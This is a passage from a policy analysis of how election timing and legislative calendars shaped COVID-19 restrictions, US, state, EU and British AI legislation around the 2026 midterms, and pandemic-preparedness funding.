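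The size of the effect is less certain. Pulejo and Querubín's preferred estimate is 17 points on the index. They compare this to the gap between Colombia, where the president faced a term limit and the score was 76.5, and France, where the president could run again and the score was 58.7. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the French election was almost two years away. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2022), in *The Political Economy of Early COVID-19 Interventions in US States*, note that Pulejo and Querubín advise caution about comparing countries and recommend studies within a single country.

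In *Elections and Policies*, Grechyna (2023) followed 54 countries week by week as they approached national elections held in the first year of the pandemic. She allowed for the number of Covid-19 deaths, lasting differences between countries and worldwide trends. The index was about 15 points higher 35 weeks before the vote than in the last week before it, and about 10 points higher 25 weeks before. Grechyna then assigned the same election dates to 54 similar countries that had no election, and found no such trend among them. Economic support, such as income payments and debt relief, did not change significantly as elections approached.

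*Elections and policies* (Grechyna, 2024) extended the study period to the end of 2022. It found that governments eased restrictions before elections in the first half of the pandemic, mostly the rules on workplaces, gatherings and public events, which affected voters directly.

According to *Balancing public health and civil liberties in times of pandemic*, the Polish health ministry cancelled most COVID-19 restrictions in the few weeks before the presidential vote of 28 June 2020, although the infection rate had not fallen substantially. *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia* reports that the Georgian government hesitated to bring back unpopular restrictions before the parliamentary election of October 2020. It cites an independent estimate that the election led to at least 100,000 additional cases and 1,250 additional deaths.

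These cases also suggest a motive unrelated to the economy. Election campaigns need rallies and meetings, and a government can't easily forbid gatherings while its own party is holding them. This conflict may explain some of the easing before elections, but it has no obvious equivalent in AI policy.

### Stricter rules in some states and regions

Studies within countries show a different pattern. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt compared American states between March and June 2020, counting Washington, DC and Puerto Rico as states. Forty-five imposed a lockdown, which lasted 52 days on average. Lockdowns lasted about ten days longer in states due to elect a governor in 2020 or 2021. The statistical evidence for that figure is weak, but the effect grew stronger when they accounted for whether the governor could run again and chose to.

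Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt considered two ways an election might influence a governor. One who needed campaign donations would want to keep businesses open, while one who wanted to look competent would want to control the disease. They take the longer lockdowns as evidence for the second. Lockdowns under Republican governors were about ten days shorter, so party mattered about as much as timing.

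Other researchers found little sign of an election effect in the same country. When Murray and colleagues compared American states instead of countries, they found that the governor's party explained most of the variation in restrictions and the timing of elections explained little. Restrictions were about 10% looser under Republicans. Pacheco and Wesselbaum (2024), in *Partisanship, elections and lockdowns*, found that having a Senate election made no difference by itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, Republican states with an election scored 0.26 below Democratic states with one, and Republican states without an election scored 0.25 below that same Democratic group. The Senate result is a weak test of self-interest, however, because governors, not senators, ordered the lockdowns.

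Arija Prieto, Antonini and colleagues (2024) studied the regions of Italy and Spain from June 2020 to July 2021 in *Political determinants of COVID-19 restrictions and vaccine rollouts*. Regional leaders who could run again were 5.8% more likely to tighten restrictions than leaders who faced a term limit. Pulejo and Querubín had also compared leaders who could and could not run again, but found the opposite.

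| Study | Places and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | 186 countries, six months from first case | Election soon or later | Looser if soon |
| Pulejo and Querubín | Countries, to 29 May 2020 | Time to election, by whether the leader could run again | Looser if near, for leaders who could run |
| Grechyna | 54 countries, first year | Same country as its election approached | Gradual easing |
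| Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt | 45 US states, March to June 2020 | Governor's election in 2020 or 2021, or later | About ten days longer, weak evidence |
| Murray and colleagues | US states, six months from first case | Governor's election in November 2020, or later | Party mattered more than timing |
| Pacheco and Wesselbaum | US states, 2020 | Senate election or none | No effect of an election alone |
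| Arija Prieto and colleagues | Italian and Spanish regions, June 2020 to July 2021 | Leader could run again or not | More tightening by those who could |

### Why the results point in opposite directions

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of countries. Grechyna found that poorer countries, less democratic countries and countries where people trust each other less accounted for the easing before elections. She estimated that the index was 0.42 points higher in poorer countries for each additional week before the election, and about 0.07 points lower in richer ones. As a rough comparison, over 35 weeks poorer countries would ease by almost 15 points and richer ones would tighten by two or three. The slight tightening in richer countries makes the American, Italian and Spanish results look much less strange.

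The easing in poorer countries may have been justified. Grechyna cites the argument that strict lockdowns suited these countries badly because their populations were younger and their health systems had less capacity. Leaders there may have copied rich countries' policies in the spring of 2020, then moved towards what their own citizens needed as the vote approached. Elections can lead governments to adopt better policies as well as worse ones, and we can't tell which happened from a change in the stringency index.

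The stage of the epidemic may matter too. The countries where Murray and colleagues found looser rules voted within six months of their first case. Most of the governors' elections that Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt examined came in November 2020, nearly eight months after the first lockdowns. By then a leader might have hoped to benefit from having kept people healthy, so the same wish to win could have led to loose rules in those countries and strict rules under the governors. But the model can fit nearly any result unless someone fixes the dates of its three periods in advance, and in March 2020 neither the researchers nor the governors could have done that with much confidence.

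Restrictions also carry different political risks for national and regional leaders. Voters hold a president responsible for the whole economy. An American governor who closed businesses in the spring of 2020 could rely on federal money to offset some of the harm, because Congress had added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. That may have made it easier to campaign as the person who protected the public. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it would fit both the looser rules of national leaders and the stricter ones in some states and regions.

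The studies also measured different things over different periods. A government can keep a mild lockdown for a long time, and a region with loose rules is more likely to tighten them than one that is already strict. Some of the results in the table might contradict each other less if the studies had all used the same measure.

### Election timing and polls on AI rules

Research on Covid-19 supports the conclusion that, in the first year of the pandemic, many national governments relaxed burdensome and visible restrictions as an election approached, especially in poorer and less democratic countries. It does not support the claim that elections generally make governments less protective. Whether a leader loosens or tightens safeguards seems to depend on whether voters are likely to feel the burden of the safeguards before the harm they are meant to prevent.

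Restricting AI may well cause economic harm before it brings any visible benefit. If an American president halted the training of the most powerful models in the spring of 2028, share prices could fall the same day, while the danger would still be a forecast. That resembles a lockdown just before an early election, when Murray and colleagues' model predicts loose rules. If AI systems had already caused a disaster that frightened the public, the president would be more like a governor who gained by looking competent. An approaching election could therefore encourage or discourage action, depending on whether such a disaster had already happened.

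President Trump cannot run again in 2028, and in Pulejo and Querubín's data the date of the election made no difference to leaders who could not run again. But a president usually wants the party's next candidate to win, so Grechyna included elections in which the incumbent could not stand. Members of Congress, moreover, have no term limit.

Opinion polls on AI rules could influence policy even if they never predict a vote. If Sheffer and colleagues are right that politicians act on their beliefs about voters, a legislator who wrongly thinks the public is indifferent to AI safety might change course after seeing good evidence. But a question such as "Should the government do more to regulate AI?" measures only a general attitude, which may not predict support for a specific policy. In their survey, Bechtel and Mannino also asked about a specific flood dam that would prevent about $20 million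 of damage. The keenest environmentalists were no more favourable to it than people with little interest in the environment, perhaps because a dam harms the landscape. Similarly, people who want AI regulated may dislike a particular licensing system once they know what it involves.

A more informative poll would first ask people which issues they care about, to see how many mention AI unprompted. Then, borrowing from the surveys by Gilens and colleagues, it would describe one rule and its drawbacks, such as higher taxes or a two-year wait for better medical software, and give the arguments on both sides. Finally, it would ask whether people would vote for a candidate who had supported the rule. Even then, the answers might not last. Support for disaster prevention fell by several points in two years, and opinion on AI could move faster, in either direction, because the technology is changing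 quickly.

Preparedness may have earned no votes in Healy and Malhotra's data because voters didn't know which candidates had supported it. Polls can't show whether voters will know on election day which candidates supported the rules they favour, so election results are better evidence. In the November 2026 midterms, for instance, researchers could compare members of Congress who campaigned on AI safety with similar members who had voted the same way but rarely mentioned it. If only the first group gained votes, lack of information would be the likelier obstacle. If neither group did, politicians would have more reason to think that voters don't reward prevention.

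## When legislatures can pass AI laws

Legislators who agree that a country needs an AI law still have to find time to pass it. In September 2026, both chambers of the US Congress returned to Washington for a brief session, then left to campaign until mid-November (Shutt, *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*, 2026).

### How elections open and close the time for legislating

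Urgent bills, above all the budget due on 1 October, fill the few working weeks before an election. Time is especially scarce in the Senate. Ending debate on a contested bill requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators and can take several days, so the majority leader rarely spends those days on a bill that may fail.

After an election, the old Congress meets in a *lame-duck session* until the new one takes over in early January. Members who are retiring or have lost their seats can vote without fear of the voters, which ought to make compromise easier. But a party that has just gained seats can expect better terms if it waits a few weeks. In December 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, said that he and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. Republicans had just won control of the Senate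 and the presidency, and Schumer told Axios that Senate Republicans abandoned more than a year of work after the election (*Capitol Hill's AI flops in review*, 2024).

A new Congress has the most time before the next election, but it starts slowly. Sponsors have to reintroduce bills that didn't pass in the last Congress. When a chamber changes hands, it also gets new committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Roll Call's *Tech policy likely set for changes after election* (2024) predicted that the last such change would reset the agenda on AI.

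Party strategy further reduces the time available to pass AI laws. Opponents can use a vote in advertisements, and few members want to enter an election year having voted against, say, a child-safety bill. A party may also prefer campaigning on a problem to sharing the credit for a law. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, thought that congressional Democrats were in this position at the start of the year. Leicht argued that if they waited for the next Congress, they could probably still get any AI law they were already being offered, on better terms and with more of the credit. In the meantime, they could keep campaigning against the technology industry and the Republicans.

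### Congress before the midterms

Congress could still pass narrow AI bills in an election year. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill the Senate passed on 13 January that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. Bills about the dangers of *frontier* models, the most capable ones, made less progress.

| Bill or sponsors | Main provision | Result by the midterms |
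|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Republican, and Trahan, Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks | No floor vote |
| Thune, Republican, and Klobuchar, Democrat | Text unpublished in mid-September | Still in negotiation |
| Hawley, Republican, and Blumenthal, Democrat | Energy Department tests advanced AI | No floor vote |
| Lieu, Democrat, and Moran, Republican | Shutdown mechanism, which the government can order companies to use | No floor vote |
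| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy, Republican) | Shutdown mechanism under the company's control | One senator blocked it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, independent, and Casar, Democrat) | Ban on superintelligent AI, pause in advanced development | No floor vote |

The Great American AI Act was the broadest of the bipartisan bills. It would require companies to publish how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The suspension reduced support for the bill among AI-safety advocates and some Democrats, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the bill. The legal research institute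 LawAI called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

In the Senate, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a successor to a bill that a committee had approved in the previous Congress. Thune told reporters he did not know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, said he saw no proposal ready for a vote, and cited the tight timetable and other priorities.

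Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to bypass the legislative timetable with a narrower AI bill, which would have required a "kill switch" controlled by the companies rather than the government. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, report that Kennedy thought a broader AI bill was "impossible" before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame-duck session too. On 16 September he therefore asked for unanimous consent, which takes minutes but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

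The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar was the most sweeping. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that the bill's supporters were appealing to possible presidential candidates as well as to Congress. A bill can serve that purpose even if it has no chance of passing before an election.

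CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by the end of September only one AI measure could plausibly pass before the election, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

### Obstacles other than the calendar

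Some of these obstacles would have remained even if the election had been a year later. President Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles most AI bills, opposed replacing state laws with a weaker federal standard.

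Paul's objection doesn't seem to come from worry about the next election either. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Paul cited the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. He is not up for re-election until 2028.

Other obstacles did come from the calendar. When the Associated Press asked members of Congress about AI, Senator Rick Scott of Florida listed their unfinished work, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him alongside Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who gave a blunter explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Warner's explanation would apply at any point in the term. The heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown only days before, but that was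 not enough to make Congress act.

The influence of campaign money on AI laws depends partly on the electoral calendar. *Super-PACs*, groups that can spend without limit to influence elections, have formed on both sides of the AI debate, and members of Congress have most reason to fear their advertisements just before an election. Leicht did not expect the groups' influence to be clear until after the midterms. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, thinks the problem of money is permanent. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he argues that technology executives write the rules for themselves and fund the politicians who pass them, and that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

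The electoral calendar explains why Congress could not finish an AI bill in September 2026, but not why no bill was close to finished. The best evidence that elections were not to blame for this comes from 2023, when Schumer led the Senate, wanted a bipartisan AI law and had a whole year without a federal election. Congress passed no general law on AI safety that year or in 2024.

### Plans for the new Congress

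Democrats won both chambers in November, but it is unclear how far AI contributed. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Both can be true, because voters can care about rising electricity bills near a data centre without having heard a candidate talk about dangerous models. The exit poll therefore gives Congress a reason to act on AI but little guidance on what to do.

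In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) estimated that Democrats would likely hold up to 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, and eleven to override a veto, along with two-thirds of the House. An AI law in 2027 therefore needs either the president's consent or many Republicans willing to vote against him. Trump softened his tone in the autumn, but Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

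Hickenlooper described the next two years as an "audition" for the presidential election, in which Democrats would show they could deliver on AI safety and other issues. He wanted the next majority leader to have a plan ready on the first day that included outside evaluation of AI models and protection against cyber and biological attacks. He also asked colleagues to consider banning *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human direction.

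AI has also become an issue in the contest for majority leader. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is running against Schumer, wants mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI escape human control. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The Senate moves like a glacier." In the same article, Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation and said that Schumer had spent months preparing so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. Casar has also made a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress. This ban is narrower than the full superintelligence ban and, unlike it, now has support from several parts of the party.

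Several members of Congress want a new committee. Senator Gallego has asked for one to be in place from the first day of the new Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing their own committee with the power to compel testimony, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

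A new committee can improve a law but also delay it. It needs members, staff and money before it can hold a hearing, and select committees can usually investigate a subject but not send a bill to the floor. Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed committee might avoid that limit because it is modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, formed in 1946, which could draft legislation for both chambers. If Congress wants a law in 2027, the existing committees will probably have to start work while any new one is still hiring staff.

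### Leicht's forecast of a short window

Leicht predicted deadlock until the midterms, followed by a brief chance to legislate between the start of the new Congress and the presidential primaries. Leicht argued that fewer members would be content to wait after the midterms, because polls would show that voters wanted some kind of law and Congress would not have passed one. Almost every faction would bring a proposal, and negotiators could combine enough of them to build a majority. Leicht thought the president would probably sign the result, because vetoing a rare consensus would hurt Vice President Vance's chances in 2028.

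The window for passing AI laws would close in late 2027, as candidates began to prepare for the primaries. Primary candidates have to stand out from rivals in their own party. Republicans sceptical of the technology industry could attack Vance over the administration's record, and AI could divide Democratic moderates from the left. Anyone who wanted to campaign on AI would then have a reason to block a compromise that might make the issue less contentious.

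Congress has so far been deadlocked on AI, as Leicht expected. Later in 2026, Leicht told the podcast ChinaTalk that the midterms might be fairly quiet on AI, and that both parties would then feel they had to act before the next election. Smith's description of the campaign roughly fits that forecast. But deadlock was easy to predict, because Congress rarely passes major technology laws. Whether it passes AI laws after the midterms will be a better test of Leicht's view.

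The Democrats' large victory could change the incentives. A party that controls Congress but not the White House can pass a compromise that the president will sign, or it can pass a stricter bill and campaign on the president's veto. Hickenlooper's "audition" could mean either. If AI matters to voters as much as the exit poll implies, campaigning on a veto becomes more tempting, and Congress could be very active on AI in 2027 without making any law.

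The window is also short. It runs for about ten months, from January to October 2027, and Congress will spend part of that time choosing leaders and organising committees. Leicht recommends that advocates prepare proposals beforehand and tie them to what members already want. For example, if Congress wants a child-safety law, that law could require tests of whether models deceive or flatter their users, which would be useful well beyond child safety. A separate bill on frontier models would be easier for negotiators to drop.

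### Whether public attention helps

More public attention might seem the obvious way to keep the window open. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that it can make policy worse.

The argument starts from the premise that AI's effects are hard to see. Faster economic growth is spread thinly across the country, while a layoff that a company blames on AI makes the news. Some of the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, may come without clear warning. So once AI becomes a major political issue, people will blame it for things it did not cause, such as a rise in unemployment during an ordinary recession. Politicians will link it to issues they already campaign on, such as the power of large corporations. Support for an AI law will then rise and fall with the economy and the public mood, and the law's contents may have little to do with the dangers of AI.

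Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large payments to people who lose their jobs, would never pass without this kind of attention. But he wants policies that do harm if they are slightly wrong to be negotiated out of the public eye, and he thinks frontier safety may be one of them. A badly drafted rule could lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public would have less influence over them. Leicht cites an earlier proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as an example of what attention produces, and calls it so incoherent that even would-be supporters defended it only as a way to "send a message".

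Hickok and Rotenberg, who campaign for public oversight of AI policy, draw the opposite lesson from the past three years. They think Schumer's mistake in 2023 was to do much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, and they objected to the off-the-record meetings at the time. Private negotiation tends to favour people who already have access to legislators. Leicht replies that supporters of regulation now have money and good connections in Washington, so this is unlike a fight between small charities and the tobacco industry.

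Leicht also concedes the democratic objection that quiet negotiation delays the public's say. He answers that elected representatives may try to work out a solution during their term, and voters can then judge what they have done. This is reasonable if AI advances slowly. But if AI that beats top experts arrives in 2027 or early 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, voters in November 2028 would be judging decisions that nobody could reverse.

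The record in Congress supports Leicht's critics on one point, that an AI bill seems to need public attention to reach the floor. Schumer's meetings came close to the conditions Leicht recommends, with low public attention and cooperation between the parties, but no safety law came out of them. Leicht is more persuasive about what happens once a bill has attention, because a Congress under pressure to act will use whatever text is available. Advocates could apply both lessons by writing a precise bill in public before an event creates widespread demand for one.

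### State and European laws

While Congress waited, three states passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

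The table measures the time from each bill's formal introduction to the first day it imposed, or will impose, a duty on a company. Durations are in months and rounded, so the parts may not add up exactly.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Duties begin | To signature | Signature to duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
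| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 | 12 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 legislature | July 2026 | January 2027 | At most 19 | 5 to 6 | At most 24 |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 38 | 8 | 45 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 38 | 14 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 38 | 42 | 79 |
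| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 38 | 50 | 87 |

The Illinois figures are upper limits, counted from the opening of the legislature in January 2025. Legislators there can replace the entire text of an old bill, so a bill can be much older than its contents.

California's twelve months also leave out an earlier attempt. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California took 23 months if the count starts with that bill. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until half a year later, and Leicht describes the version that became law as weakened.

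If a member of Congress introduced a frontier AI bill in January 2027, its first duties would begin in January 2028 at California's pace and in November 2028, the month of the presidential election, at New York's. They would begin in October 2030 at the pace of the EU's first bans. All three dates fall after 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. The duties would have a good chance of being in force by Sentinel's date of about 2028 only at California's pace.

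Congress could save time by copying state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the state bills that became law were modest and matched what companies already did, while the strictest bills failed. A federal version could take effect within weeks because companies would have little to change. But a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system, and stronger duties take longer to put into effect. Illinois, for example, will not require audits until 2028, a year after the rest of its law takes effect.

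Elections had little to do with the delays to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models midway. The European Parliament's election of June 2024 probably helped, because negotiators wanted to finish before the old Parliament broke up. The later postponement happened mainly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Legislators may finish a text sooner when an election date is fixed, but that doesn't speed up preparatory work such as writing standards.

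Having several legislatures improves the odds that at least one will act. If three legislatures each had a one-in-three chance of passing a law in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

The three bills' chances of passing are linked. The same companies lobby in every state capital and could defeat all three, but states also copy each other, which makes the second law easier to pass than the first. An election also doesn't stop every legislature at the same time. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law about four months before his own election, when most members of Congress had given up on passing AI laws until after the midterms.

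One state's law can protect people elsewhere, since anyone can read a framework that a company publishes to comply with California's law. But people elsewhere have no vote on that law, and a state has no control over national security or exports of advanced chips. Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the sponsors of the Great American AI Act expect to "federalize" all three state laws. If Congress replaced them with a federal system that took another year to start, companies could have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

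### The British sequence

The British government is much less constrained by the legislative calendar, but it has chosen to wait. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

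This order makes some sense because most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and a strict British law might only persuade them to release their models elsewhere. Agreed principles would also make it easier to write a British law that fits with other countries' rules. But the G20 decides by consensus, so one reluctant government could delay the compact, and the British bill with it, or leave the compact with little substance.

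If the G20 agrees on the compact at the end of 2027 and ministers introduce a bill in January 2028, Parliament will have at most 19 months before the last possible election date, in August 2029. That is enough time to pass a law, but at New York's pace its first duties would begin in November 2029, under the next government. Ministers could shorten the delay by publishing a draft bill during the negotiations, which Parliament could examine in 2027 and then amend to include whatever the G20 agreed. The draft would also show other governments what Britain is willing to require of companies at home.

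## Yearly budgets and pandemic preparedness

A US appropriation usually covers one year, even when the work it pays for takes much longer. Congress has funded pandemic preparedness through such yearly votes for two decades, but it also experimented with longer funding in Project BioShield, for which it set aside ten years of money at once.

### How money reaches a programme

An authorisation often states how much Congress may spend on a programme and until when, but the appropriation that follows can be much smaller. In 2013, for example, Congress authorised an average of $560 million a year for buying drugs and vaccines against biological and similar attacks, then appropriated $255 million for the first year. Congress can also keep funding a programme whose authorisation has expired. This is common enough that the Senate Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2027 *Explanatory Statement for Departments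 of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* tells agencies to list the last year of authorisation for every programme they run.

If Congress has not passed an appropriation by 1 October, it can pass a stopgap, known as a *continuing resolution*, which usually holds each programme at the previous year's rate of spending and bars new projects. If it passes neither, much of the government shuts down. In July 2026 the House passed a stopgap to avoid a third shutdown since the previous September, though *House votes to extend government funding* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that its future in the Senate was uncertain.

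Late budgets are normal. The agreement on the Commerce Department's funding for fiscal 2026 came in January 2026, three months into the fiscal year. On 12 November 2026, six weeks into fiscal 2027, the Senate's next bill for the department, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft. An agency that wants to double its testing staff in October may therefore have to wait until winter or spring for permission, and then has only half a year to use the money.

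After a disaster, Congress can pass an emergency supplemental appropriation, which adds money mid-year and is usually exempt from the normal spending limits. These appropriations can be very large, but they can also come late. In February 2016, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight the mosquito-borne Zika virus. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after most of the summer mosquito season had passed. In the meantime, officials used money left over from the Ebola epidemic.

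### Panic and neglect

Public health experts call the resulting pattern "panic and neglect" because money arrives in a crisis and then stops once the crisis is out of the news. Reiling (2026), writing for GHTC, a coalition that lobbies for global health research, says that money to develop drugs and vaccines for emerging diseases has come mainly from supplemental spending bills passed after Ebola, Zika and Covid-19. The federal agency responsible for this work has a division for such diseases but no dedicated, predictable funding for it. The agency and its outside partners estimate the need at $775 million.

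After the anthrax attacks of 2001, in which letters containing the bacterium killed five people, the federal government set up its main fund for buying *medical countermeasures*, meaning drugs, vaccines and tests for use in an attack or epidemic. *The Project BioShield Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2014), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, gives a series of official figures for the fund.

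| Period | Fund for buying countermeasures against attacks |
|---|---|
| Before and during the attacks | No such fund |
| Fiscal 2004, the first budget for the fund | $5.593 billion for ten years, or $559 million a year |
| Fiscal 2004–2013, actual purchases | $3.309 billion, or about $330 million a year |
| Fiscal 2014, first yearly appropriation | $255 million |

The yearly sum for purchases fell by more than half once the original money ran out, but this is weaker evidence of panic followed by neglect than it appears, because money moved from buying finished products to developing new ones. In fiscal 2014 Congress gave $415 million directly to the development of countermeasures, which it had previously paid for out of the ten-year fund. Purchases and development together received $670 million that year, more than the fund's original yearly average.

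Some of the rise and fall in spending is also sensible. Nobody could have ordered a Covid-19 vaccine in 2018, and a government that buys everything in advance will throw much of it away because stockpiled drugs expire. The harm comes from losing things that money cannot quickly replace, such as trained staff, working laboratories and companies willing to do the research.

The Congressional Research Service also explains why Congress might lose interest in BioShield. It is hard to tell how much safer the programme has made the country, as with Fishman and Klunover's floodgate. After years without another attack, legislators could also decide that the risk no longer justified the cost.

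### The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act

Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina and a scare over bird flu. The act put the health department in charge of the medical side of federal emergency response. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to take countermeasures through late-stage development. By 2025 BARDA had helped 95 products win approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reauthorizing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)*.

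Congress has renewed the act twice, each time adding measures in response to the latest outbreaks. The 2013 renewal followed the H1N1 flu pandemic, which had mainly affected children, and added provisions for treating children in emergencies. The 2019 renewal followed Ebola and Zika and added programmes on infectious disease. Many of the act's provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress has not passed a full renewal since, even though Covid-19 was far worse than the outbreaks that led to the earlier renewals.

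Congress did respond to Covid-19 in other ways, including by passing the PREVENT Pandemics Act at the end of 2022. The act amended parts of the older law and gave a legal basis to some programmes that agencies had set up during the pandemic. The lapse also did less damage than it might seem. Most of the expired provisions only authorised spending, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) explains, and Congress kept spending without them. In fiscal 2024 it continued to fund the two main grant programmes, which help state and local health departments and hospitals prepare for emergencies. For fiscal 2025 it passed a stopgap that kept most of the federal health department's funding at the 2024 level.

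Other provisions had real end dates. One let states reassign certain federally funded health workers to an emergency, and others set up committees to advise on protecting children, older people and people with disabilities. Congress extended seven such provisions until the end of 2024, according to the 2024 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report, and later until 30 September 2025. Officials who rely on these powers cannot plan on having them past the next end date.

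The country also lost the improvements that a renewal would have made. The Senate committee's version, for example, covered drug shortages and laboratory safety. Companies lost some confidence too, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), though a bill's sponsors have reason to stress the harm of not passing it. The clearest harm is that programmes became easier to overlook. When the Trump administration proposed eliminating or moving several of them in its fiscal 2026 budget, Congress had not agreed on an up-to-date law stating their purpose.

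Renewal failed for several reasons, only some of them electoral. In July 2023 a House committee approved two bills along party lines. Democrats objected that the bills did nothing about drug shortages, according to the American Hospital Association. In December 2024 negotiators added a renewal to a stopgap spending bill that had to pass before the holidays. Congress removed the renewal, along with much else, after President-elect Trump's transition team complained about the size of the package, according to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026). Schumer's AI legislation failed in the same weeks.

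Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the Great American AI Act, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill on 24 November 2026. It must pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The bill has support from both parties, but so did the 2024 version. The easiest way to pass it is still to attach it to a larger spending bill, which others might want to shrink.

### Project BioShield

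After 2001 the US government wanted treatments for anthrax, smallpox and other possible weapons, but drug companies saw little reason to make them. Development could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the diseases were rare, and the main customer would be the government, which could change its mind.

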